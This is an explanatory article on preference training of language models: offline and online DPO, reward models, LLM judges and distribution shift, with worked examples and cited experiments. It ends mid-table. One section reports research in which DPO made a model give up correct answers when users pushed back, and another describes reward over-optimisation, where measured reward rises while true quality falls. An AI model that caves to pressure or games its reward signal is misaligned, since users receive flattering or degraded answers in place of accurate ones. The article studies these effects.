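# Offline and online preference optimisation, and reward models and LLM judges as sources of preference signal

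## How preference data trains a language model

Preference optimisation is a stage of training in which a large language model learns from comparisons of the form "this response is better than that one". It follows pre-training, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and usually follows supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Developers use it for qualities that can't be checked against an answer key, such as tone, helpfulness or declining requests appropriately. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

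In preference training, a developer has to choose where the compared responses come from and how to rank them. The developer can collect the responses once and keep them fixed, or have the model generate new ones as it trains. The rankings can come from people, a separate model trained to predict people's rankings, or a general language model prompted to act as a judge.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places preference training between supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which handles mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. He describes what preference training teaches as largely a matter of style. To illustrate the effect of post-training as a whole, he compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama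 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pre-trained, completed the sentence with George W. Bush and then continued into executive orders, gambling legislation and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave only the name and the dates of office.

### The policy, the starting model and the preference pair

Researchers call the model in training the policy, a word from reinforcement learning. A language model generates text one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying those probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write this for a prompt x and a response y of T tokens as

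π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The policy π is therefore a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training shifts probability away from some responses and towards others.

Preference training begins from a supervised fine-tuned model, called the starting model here (many papers use "reference model" and write π_ref). The policy, which is the model being trained, is initially identical to the starting model. Training then changes the policy, while a frozen copy of the starting model is usually kept to measure how far the policy has moved.

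The data consist of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the conventional procedure, which *DxHF* (2025) describes, an annotator reads both responses in full and selects one. This takes a lot of reading for a single bit of information, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that comparisons are often easier to collect than answers written by experts. A comparison also includes an example of what to avoid, which a demonstration lacks.

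### From comparisons to rewards

A pair records which response won and nothing about the margin. To get from wins to something a training algorithm can maximise, most methods assume that every response has a hidden numerical quality, its reward, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often one response beats the other. The usual version of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. For two responses to the same prompt, with rewards r₁ and r₂,

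P(first preferred) = e^{r₁} / (e^{r₁} + e^{r₂}) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^{−z}) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the rewards are 2 and 1. Then σ(1) is about 0.73, so out of a hundred annotators roughly 73 would pick the first response. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, and a score of 2 on a question about Paris need not mean a better answer than a score of 1 on a question about tax. Bradley–Terry also makes a fairly strong assumption about how consistent people's preferences are. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C about 88% of the time. Real annotators may not follow this pattern. If most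 people in a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of rewards fits their preferences.

Fitting rewards to data is straightforward once the assumption is in place. A network takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a number, and training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

over all pairs. If the network scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it has the order backwards by one point, the loss is 1.31. The result is a reward model.

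### What the training maximises

With a reward in hand, the obvious goal would be to make the policy produce responses with the highest possible reward. Nearly everyone adds a restraint. In words, the goal is to maximise the expected reward of the policy's responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In symbols:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response sampled from the policy, and E is the average over both. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the policy and the starting model are identical, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to responses that the starting model rarely produced. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

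Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 2 and 1, and the starting model gives each half the time. With β set to 1, a policy identical to the starting model has an average reward of 1.5 and no penalty. A policy that always gives the better answer has a reward of 2 but a penalty of log 2, about 0.69, so its total of 1.31 is lower than the starting model's. The optimal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, for a total of 1.62. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives the better answer more than 99.9% of the time, and with β at 10, about 52% of the time.

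The penalty holds the policy back from some responses with a higher reward because the reward is only an estimate. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, since an unrestrained policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert explains that with a large β the policy hardly moves, while with a small β it is free to deviate and can over-optimise. Over-optimisation begins when the measured reward keeps rising but the true quality of the responses starts to fall.

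KL divergence also helps in comparing methods fairly, which is difficult because they differ in their settings and in how much compute they use. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compare policies that have the same KL divergence from the starting model. This comparison ignores compute, as they acknowledge, and online training uses more of it than offline training.

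The traditional way to pursue this goal is policy-gradient training, which samples responses from the policy, scores them, and raises or lowers the probability of each according to whether it scored above or below expectation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates the expected score with a second trained network, the value model, and clips each update so that a single batch cannot change the policy too much. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no value model. Instead, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in that work, and compares each score with the group's average.

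Dropping the value model saves a lot of memory, since it is typically about as large as the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists four models that PPO-based RLHF must hold in memory at once: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal, but its loss trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

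### Where the responses come from

Offline training uses a fixed set of preference pairs, collected and labelled before training starts, while online training generates and labels new responses as the model trains. The procedures can otherwise be identical. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, both use the same prompts and minimise the same loss, but the online version samples its responses from the current policy instead of taking them from a fixed dataset.

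Offline and online training are the ends of a continuous range, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes with a single number, s. One copy of the model is trained while another generates responses, and the trained weights are copied to the generator every s updates. When s is 1, each batch of responses comes from the latest policy and training is fully online. When s is infinite, the generator stays at the starting model and training is offline. Anything in between is semi-online, and the paper tests values of 5, 10 and 100. Iterative training is an older, coarser variety in which the model trains on an entire dataset before generating the next one.

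Many papers use "online" and "on-policy" as near-synonyms, but Zhao and colleagues distinguish them. Training is offline if it uses a fixed dataset and online if it keeps gathering new data. Data are on-policy if the current policy generated the responses, and off-policy if another model or an earlier version of the policy did.

Offline training can begin with on-policy data, so the offline/online and off-policy/on-policy distinctions do not always coincide. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline for DPO, the starting model generates two responses to each prompt, people label them, and training runs on the resulting dataset. The dataset stays fixed, so the training is offline. At the first step, the policy is still the starting model, so the pairs are on-policy. After the first update, the policy has changed, so the pairs are off-policy, and the gap grows as training continues.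 Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) class such training as off-policy for this reason in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. With a public dataset whose responses come from unrelated models, the pairs are off-policy from the first step.

Fresh data can also be slightly off-policy. In semi-online training with s = 10, the newest responses may come from a copy of the policy that is nine updates old. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when PPO makes several updates on one batch. Being off-policy is therefore a matter of degree, and a batch that is nine updates old is much less off-policy than a dataset that another company's model produced two years earlier.

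### Who ranks them

The ranking is, in principle, a separate decision. Guo and colleagues illustrate their method with a user who asks for places to visit in Paris. One response suggests Notre-Dame, and the other advises skipping Paris for a trip to the countryside. The table shows how this question is handled under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Source of the two answers | How one becomes "chosen" | What happens next |
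|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs, human labels | A model generates both before training starts | An annotator reads both and picks one | The pair stays in the dataset unchanged; Rafailov and colleagues outline DPO this way |
| Fixed pairs, judge labels | A model generates both before training starts | A language model, prompted with the question and both answers, names the better one | The pair stays in the dataset unchanged |
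| Fresh pairs, reward model | The current policy generates several answers during training | A reward model scores each; the highest becomes chosen and the lowest rejected | The policy updates, and later pairs come from newer versions of it; Lanchantin and colleagues build pairs for DPO this way |
| Fresh pairs, judge | The current policy generates both during training | A prompted language model names the better one | The policy updates, and the next pair comes from the new version; Guo and colleagues train this way |

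At the start of training, the four arrangements might well produce the same pair with the same label, since almost any rater would prefer the answer recommending Notre-Dame to the one advising against Paris. If training works, the policy soon stops telling people to avoid Paris, and a fresh pair then compares two sensible itineraries. The fixed dataset, however, still contains the advice to avoid Paris, and training keeps lowering the probability of that answer long after the policy has become unlikely to produce it.

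Reward models and judges can both score single responses instead of comparing pairs, and PPO and GRPO can train on those scores. For example, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to write plans for experiments in AI alignment research. One of the baselines trained Haiku directly against scores from another instance of Haiku, prompted with grading instructions. Such a set-up still encodes preferences, both in the instructions and in whatever the grading model absorbed in its own training.

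### Why the two choices are linked

The table has no row for fresh pairs with human labels. This arrangement is mathematically possible, since the loss is the same whoever supplies the label, but the obstacle is the number of labels it would need.

Guo and colleagues trained with 128 pairs per step and plotted results out to 12,000 steps, which makes 1,536,000 comparisons for one training run. If each comparison takes a minute, which is a guess and probably a low one for reading two full responses, the total is 25,600 hours, or about thirteen working years for a single annotator. Hiring more annotators would shorten the wait but not lower the cost. Even with 128 annotators each making one comparison per step, the run would take 200 hours of uninterrupted labelling, and expensive hardware would stand idle while they read. A shorter run would still need many comparisons, because Guo and colleagues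 found that a visible change in the model's behaviour took about 2,000 steps, or some 256,000 comparisons. They call human feedback at this pace "prohibitively expensive", though they note that a system with real users could in principle collect it from its users.

Offline training puts no time pressure on the labeller. Annotators can work slowly and carefully, the dataset can take months to assemble, and the same labels can be used in any number of training runs. Training in rounds also leaves some time for labelling, since people can label a batch of new responses between rounds. The closer training comes to fully online, the less time people have to label, and at s = 1 the next update cannot start until the current responses are labelled.

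In practice, then, training online means having a model rank the responses. With a reward model, people still supply the original judgements, but only once. Tang and colleagues stress that their online method's reward model learned from the same pairs that the offline method trained on directly, so the online run had new responses but no new human labels. A prompted judge needs no preference dataset of its own, so it removes even the initial labelling.

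Ranking responses by machine can also take a lot of compute. In the Claude experiments, the expert grader was Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model that could use up to 32,000 tokens for reasoning before it gave a score. The researchers treat training on its scores for every response as an upper limit on performance and describe it as impractical for ordinary use. In their own method, the small model scores the responses during training, and the expert grader scores only a limited number of samples.

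## The case for training on a fixed preference dataset

DPO on a fixed dataset removes the need to generate and rank responses during training. There is a short algebraic argument that this loses nothing, at least in ideal conditions.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual RLHF objective, reward minus KL penalty. Both parts are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit inside one:

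maximise over π: E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Since r/β equals log e^{r/β}, the two terms then merge:

minimise over π: E[log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · e^{r(x, y)/β}) )]

The denominator is the starting model's probability for a response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. If these products added up to 1 over all responses, they would form a probability distribution and the whole expression would be a KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions match. They generally don't add up to 1, so the next step is to divide them by their sum, Z(x):

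π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^{r(x, y)/β} / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x) shifts the objective by log Z(x), which doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy is still the one that matches this distribution, and π* is the exact solution of the RLHF objective. In the earlier example, a prompt has two possible answers, worth 2 and 1, which the starting model gives equally often. With β = 1, the products are 0.5 × e² = 3.69 and 0.5 × e = 1.36. Dividing each by their sum, 5.05, gives probabilities of 73% and 27%.

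For real prompts nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of a hundred tokens. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example, the better answer's probability rose from 50% to 73%, and log(0.73/0.5) is 0.38. Adding log 5.05, which is 1.62, gives its reward of 2.

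The unknown term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt and is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

P(chosen preferred) = σ( β log(π*(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log(π*(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)) )

Here y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. Everything on the right is now a probability that a language model can compute. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π* and maximising the probability of the observed labels gives the DPO loss:

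−log σ( β log(π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log(π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)) )

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. At the start of training the policy equals the starting model, so both responses in every pair have an implicit reward of zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

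Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by how wrong the policy's current ranking is. A pair that the policy ranks correctly by a margin of 3 gets a weight of 0.05, while a pair it ranks incorrectly by the same margin gets 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

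### What the derivation promises

In ideal conditions, minimising the DPO loss on a set of preference pairs produces the same policy as training a reward model on those pairs and then running reinforcement learning against it. DPO requires no separate reward model and no sampling. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that writing the reward in terms of the policy doesn't rule anything out, because for any reward function, some policy's implicit reward produces the same preferences and the same optimum.

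The ideal conditions include several assumptions. Preferences have to follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the pairs have to determine the reward of every response that matters. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO can reach the exact optimum only with an infinite preference dataset. Rafailov and colleagues also assume that the starting model wrote the responses in the dataset. When the pairs come from another model that isn't available, they first fine-tune on the chosen responses so that the starting model at least resembles the source.

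### Cost, and a test on research agents

A DPO run is close to ordinary supervised training. It generates no text and has no second network that could destabilise it. Lambert fits the core of the loss into four lines of code. He adds that, since the starting model never changes, a developer can compute its probabilities once and store them, which cuts peak memory by about half.

Training on a fixed dataset saves the most when responses are slow and expensive to generate. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train "deep research" agents, models that answer a question by searching the web over many steps. They first tried online training with GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. Fifty training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each took 20 to 30 minutes. The bursts of simultaneous searches also risked hitting the search provider's rate limits.

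OffSeeker was built without any online training. Proprietary models produced 33,000 demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then made several attempts at each task, and a language model scored them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO.

DPO improved the fine-tuned model on all six benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 3.9 points. The closest comparison is WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size that was trained online. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, OffSeeker scored higher on three benchmarks, including GAIA (51.5 against 47.6), and lower on the other three, including the Chinese-language BrowseComp-ZH (26.6 against 31.8). This is a respectable result for a much simpler procedure, but it doesn't show that online training adds little. In the same results table, reinforcement learning raised the BrowseComp-ZH score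 of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3 to 44.1, though DeepDive-9B's score fell from 15.7 to 15.1.

OffSeeker's pairs came from the same fine-tuned model that DPO then trained, so although the training is called offline, the data were on-policy at the first update. The experiment supports training on a single batch of the model's own attempts, but gives little evidence about using data from unrelated models.

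The pairs were not free either. Each task yields at most four pairs from four attempts, so 21,000 pairs imply at least 21,000 attempts. When Zhou and colleagues estimate other projects' costs, they assume 15 searches per task and a dollar per thousand searches. At those rates, their own attempts would have cost at least $315, close to the cost of fifty steps of GRPO. They report a cost of zero because they count only searches made during training. The real saving comes from reuse, because they published the pairs and the next team can train on them without paying for any searches.

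Several model developers still find offline preference training worthwhile. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, all from the second half of 2025, as models that use it. He regards DPO as "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model", because laboratories with enough engineers can get higher peak performance from other methods.

### When a fixed dataset beats the model's own responses

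Sun and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from static responses in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, or from its own responses. They ran DPO for two rounds on three models and tried every combination of the two sources. One preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs, so the labelling was the same for both sources. The scores below are win rates against reference responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length.

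| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own responses | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from the static ones. Zephyr gained more from the static ones, and its best result by a wide margin came from training on static data first and then on its own responses. Phi-2 did slightly better with static data throughout.

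Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of alignment. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model rarely produces a good response, so it benefits from varied examples that show it what people prefer. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model already has a rough idea of what people prefer and benefits from high-quality responses. To separate the effect of variety from that of who wrote the data, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than the static ones but less varied. These added 5.4 points to the untrained Zephyr, compared with 12.7 from static data. After a round of training on static data, the Llama-3 responses added 8.6 points, while more static data added 3.0.

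They also propose a test for telling which stage a model is in. For each prompt, a preference model compares two of the policy's own responses with two from the dataset, and the developer trains on whichever source wins more often. The test picked the better source for all three models at the start. It failed for the Zephyr model that had already trained on its own responses, where it favoured training on them again although training on the dataset gave a larger gain (8.5 points against 5.5).

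The test suggests that preference training works better on better responses, and that a weak model's own are usually worse than the dataset's, which is a simpler explanation than two stages. Most of the evidence for a transition between stages comes from Zephyr. Phi-2 and two other small models in the study, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, scored below 10% whatever data they were trained on, and most of the changes were under three points. The results also fitted the two stages less well when Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with another loss, SLiC-HF. Llama-3 trained on static data and then on its own responses fell to 12.7%, about half its score before any training. The results are still a good reason for a developer with a weak starting model to begin with a fixed dataset, but Zephyr's 33.3% doesn't justify using only that dataset.

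### Learning from the gap between two weak models

A fixed dataset can include responses that the policy could not have written, such as those of a much larger model. The recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, relied on large models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, to respond to 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the responses at a cost of roughly $10,000.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, asked how much of this strength DPO needs. They kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter starting model. For every prompt, they took the chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge. The 3B model scored about the same as the model they were training, and the 1.5B model was clearly worse. Even so, training on these pairs raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared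 with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data.

Their explanation is that DPO learns from the difference, or delta, between the two responses, which can point in a useful direction even when both are mediocre. In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, making almost every word a heading. The policy had learned to add headings, and it used far more than any response in the training data. The result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can amplify a difference nobody wanted.

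*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on another open family of models, describes the same principle applied to reasoning. Further supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's reasoning traces made the model worse, but training it with DPO on pairs of those same traces and even weaker responses improved it.

More recent work casts doubt on how far the recipe generalises. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. A rule that ignores quality and picks the response with bullet points, guessing when there is a tie, will match the label 75% of the time:

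accuracy = ½ + ½ · |0.8 − 0.3| = 0.75

If bullet points appear mostly in the chosen responses, DPO can lower its loss by learning to favour bullet points. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce this problem. Using many models weakens the shortcut because bullet points then appear in both chosen and rejected responses.

In their experiments, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average when trained on its original preference dataset, which used responses from many models and a language model as judge. When trained on the same prompts with responses from a single pair of models and no judge, it lost 0.1 points, averaged over several such pairs. Six other models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters showed a similar gap. Using responses from more models, still without a judge, closed part of the gap for most of them.

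These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who used a single pair of source models to match the performance of the original OLMo 2 data on a 7-billion-parameter model (55.0 against 54.8). The two teams used different source models and benchmarks, and neither team's experiments isolate the cause of the discrepancy. Both teams trained on fixed data, so their disagreement is more about how to build a dataset than whether to use one. Until someone resolves it, drawing on several source models looks safer.

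### How much inspection reveals

A developer can read a fixed dataset before training on it, search it for problems and remove bad examples. This is a limited advantage over online training, where responses exist for only a few seconds during the run.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user pushes back. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after. Nobody would have predicted this increase from reading the data. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none of which showed the model giving up a correct answer. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by an attribution method made little difference.

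The cause was the choice of source models. Half of the main dataset was delta-learning pairs, with chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and DPO passed on that difference through responses that looked harmless. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels without changing the text, the rate fell to 0.6%.

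The researchers could make that swap only because the dataset was fixed and public. Reading the data had not revealed the source, but they found it by retraining on the same responses with one thing changed.

### How the chosen response can become less likely

Critics of DPO often point out that its loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely.

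Suppose β is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected response by 20. The margin is 0.1 × (−10 + 20) = 1, so the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31. The loss improves even though the chosen response is now about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) less likely than before training.

The probability lost by the chosen and rejected responses moves to other responses. If the two each start at 10% and end at 5% and 1% respectively, the loss falls slightly, to 0.62, while the total probability of responses that no annotator compared rises from 80% to 94%. The preference pair provides no information about the quality of those responses.

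Lambert shows a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the chosen response's log-probability drifted down.

The problem arises because β log Z(x) cancels in the derivation. At the true optimum, a response gains probability if its reward is above this term and loses probability if it is below. Without the term, a finite set of pairs fixes the reward gap between two responses but not whether either gains or loses probability.

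If both responses in a pair are poor, the ideal policy makes both less likely, which may be part of why pairs of weak responses can help a stronger model. A fall in both likelihoods does harm when both responses are good. Geng and colleagues saw this when they paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. All three models were much stronger than the 8-billion-parameter model being trained. The likelihood of both responses fell during DPO, and the trained model ended up worse than it started. These were the only two of the 21 Qwen pairings they tried that did harm. Strong responses therefore don't guarantee a good dataset if the rejected ones are also strong.

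### Distribution shift and importance weighting

The other main objection is distribution shift. As the policy moves away from the model that generated the dataset's responses, the labels become less relevant to the policy's behaviour.

The shift also weakens the restraint on the policy. The KL penalty in the original objective averages over the policy's own responses, while DPO only ever computes probabilities for responses in the dataset. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show what this does. Let ρ be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. Near the start of training, where ρ is close to zero, the loss is approximately

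log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The middle term rewards a wider gap, and the squared term limits it. If the responses come from the current policy, the squared term pushes in the same direction as a KL penalty. If they come from the starting model, this holds only while the two models are close. Once they move apart, the squared term still limits how far the policy shifts on the dataset's responses, but it can raise the probability of responses outside the dataset.

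Defenders of offline training have a reply from statistics. Importance weighting estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another, by counting each sample more or less heavily according to how likely it is under each. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the DPO loss for each pair by

w = (π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) × (π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x))

If the policy has become twice as likely to give each of the two responses, the pair gets four times the weight. In theory, the weighted loss on old data equals, on average, the loss on fresh data. A few very large weights could dominate a batch, so the method caps them.

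One test of weighted DPO used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts. With a weak penalty for drifting from the reference model (β = 0.01), standard DPO peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then got worse, as did a variant with an extra loss term for imitating the chosen responses, an obvious way to counter the fall in their probability. The weighted version kept improving or held steady. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for standard DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the weighted version scored 6.3%, against 5.8% for standard DPO and 6.9% for χPO, which penalises drift more strongly. The gains are modest, and all the baselines were offline methods, so the results don't show that weighting closes the gap with online training.

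Reweighting the pairs probably can't provide information about the new responses. The pair from before, whose log-probabilities changed by −10 and −20, has a weight of e⁻³⁰, or about one ten-trillionth, so it effectively drops out of training. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the probability ratios shrank as training went on, leaving fewer and fewer pairs with any influence, and they compare the effect to early stopping. This helps limit over-optimisation and explains why the policy stopped drifting without anyone monitoring it.

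The guarantee also assumes that the starting model could have produced anything the policy now produces. This holds in theory because a language model gives almost every string some probability. But a response with a one-in-a-billion chance under the starting model will almost certainly be missing from a real dataset, so it has no label to reweight.

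## The case for sampling from the model during training

A dataset collected before training has no labels for responses that the policy only begins to write later. Online training adds these labels by labelling what the policy writes at each stage. The argument for this is that users will read the trained model's own responses, so training should correct those responses. Because training changes what the model writes, new responses have to be labelled as training continues.

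The way language models generate text makes this more pressing. Zhao and colleagues treat each partial response as a state in which the model picks its next token. That token becomes part of the next state, so a small change early in a response can lead to continuations that are not in the dataset. Suppose a policy learns to start its answers to coding questions with a short plan. The quality of its answers now depends on how well it follows the plan, and comparisons between answers without plans contain no information about that.

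### Initial and gradual mismatch

Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mismatch between a dataset's responses and the policy's own. An initial mismatch is present from the start if another model wrote the dataset, and a gradual mismatch grows as the policy changes.

To check for the initial mismatch, they took GPT-2 Large as the policy and measured how likely it was to produce its own responses and those of PaLM 2-S, a much newer Google model. GPT-2 gave PaLM's responses clearly lower probability than its own, including those that annotators had rejected. DPO on PaLM's responses would therefore mostly adjust the probabilities of text that GPT-2 would hardly ever write.

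Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's responses, or using that model to generate them, addresses only the mismatch between the dataset and the policy at the start of training. A strong KL penalty limits the mismatch that develops during training, but only by limiting how much the policy can change.

### Online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues' method, online AI feedback, keeps only the prompts from the preference dataset and replaces the rest with a loop:

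1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample two responses to each from the current policy.
3. Prompt a second language model, the judge, to pick the better one.
4. Apply the DPO loss to these pairs, update the policy and return to step 1.

The judge reads each pair in both orders and answers "1" or "2". Averaging the probabilities of those two tokens over both orders gives the preference.

In this loop, the policy's parameters determine both the probabilities in the DPO loss and which responses the policy samples. An exact gradient would cover both effects and would also have to pass through the judge's choice. Guo and colleagues block the gradient at the sampling and ranking steps, so the update treats the two responses as fixed text. Each step is then an ordinary DPO step on a new batch, which makes the method easy to add to existing code. The method also works with any loss that takes preference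 pairs. However, the update ignores how a change in the parameters will alter the next samples.

### How online DPO did against offline DPO

The main experiments used PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in its family, as the policy and the large PaLM 2-L as the judge. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and two dialogue tasks, which tested helpfulness and harmlessness. On summarisation, offline DPO improved quickly, but its win rate against the starting model dropped sharply at around step 3,500. Online DPO kept improving and overtook offline DPO after step 4,000.

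The human evaluation used the best version of each model, so the late drop in the offline run can't explain the results. Raters scored responses from 1 to 5.

| Task | Online wins | Ties | Online loses | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

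The online versions of two other preference losses, IPO and SLiC, had a similar advantage on summarisation, winning 64.8% and 71.4% of comparisons. Online DPO also produced much longer responses, which raters often favour. When Guo and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the online model still scored higher.

These differences are large, but they may not be due to fresh sampling alone, because the labeller also changed. The offline runs learned from human labels, while the online runs learned from labels produced by PaLM 2-L.

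Guo and colleagues' other experiments suggest that online DPO depends heavily on the labeller. They repeated online DPO on summarisation with smaller judges and had Gemini Pro, another Google model, compare the results with offline DPO. Online DPO won 82.1% of the time with PaLM 2-L as judge, 46.7% with PaLM 2-S and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS, although all three runs sampled responses from the model being trained. Human raters found a smaller gap for the weakest judge, scoring the model trained with PaLM 2-XS 3.41 and the offline DPO model 3.46. In another run, online DPO with labels from a reward model won less than 30% of comparisons with the version that used PaLM 2-L directly.

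A weak judge did better on the helpfulness task, where a PaLM 2-S policy with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as its judge beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time. So training on fresh responses with machine labels can beat training on old responses with human labels, depending on the judge and the task. The 63.7% in the human evaluation reflects the combined effect of changing the sampling and the labeller.

### How much refreshing is enough

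The experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues are a cleaner test because the same labeller ranks the responses in every run. All runs start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the offline run trains on that model's own responses. The offline data therefore match the model at the start of training, and a mismatch develops only as the model changes.

Training on open-ended requests ran for 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, picked the best and worst responses to form each pair. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each pair consisted of a correct response and an incorrect one. As before, s is the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. The first two columns give accuracy on mathematics problems, and the last two give scores on open-ended requests, with GPT-4o as evaluator.

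| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
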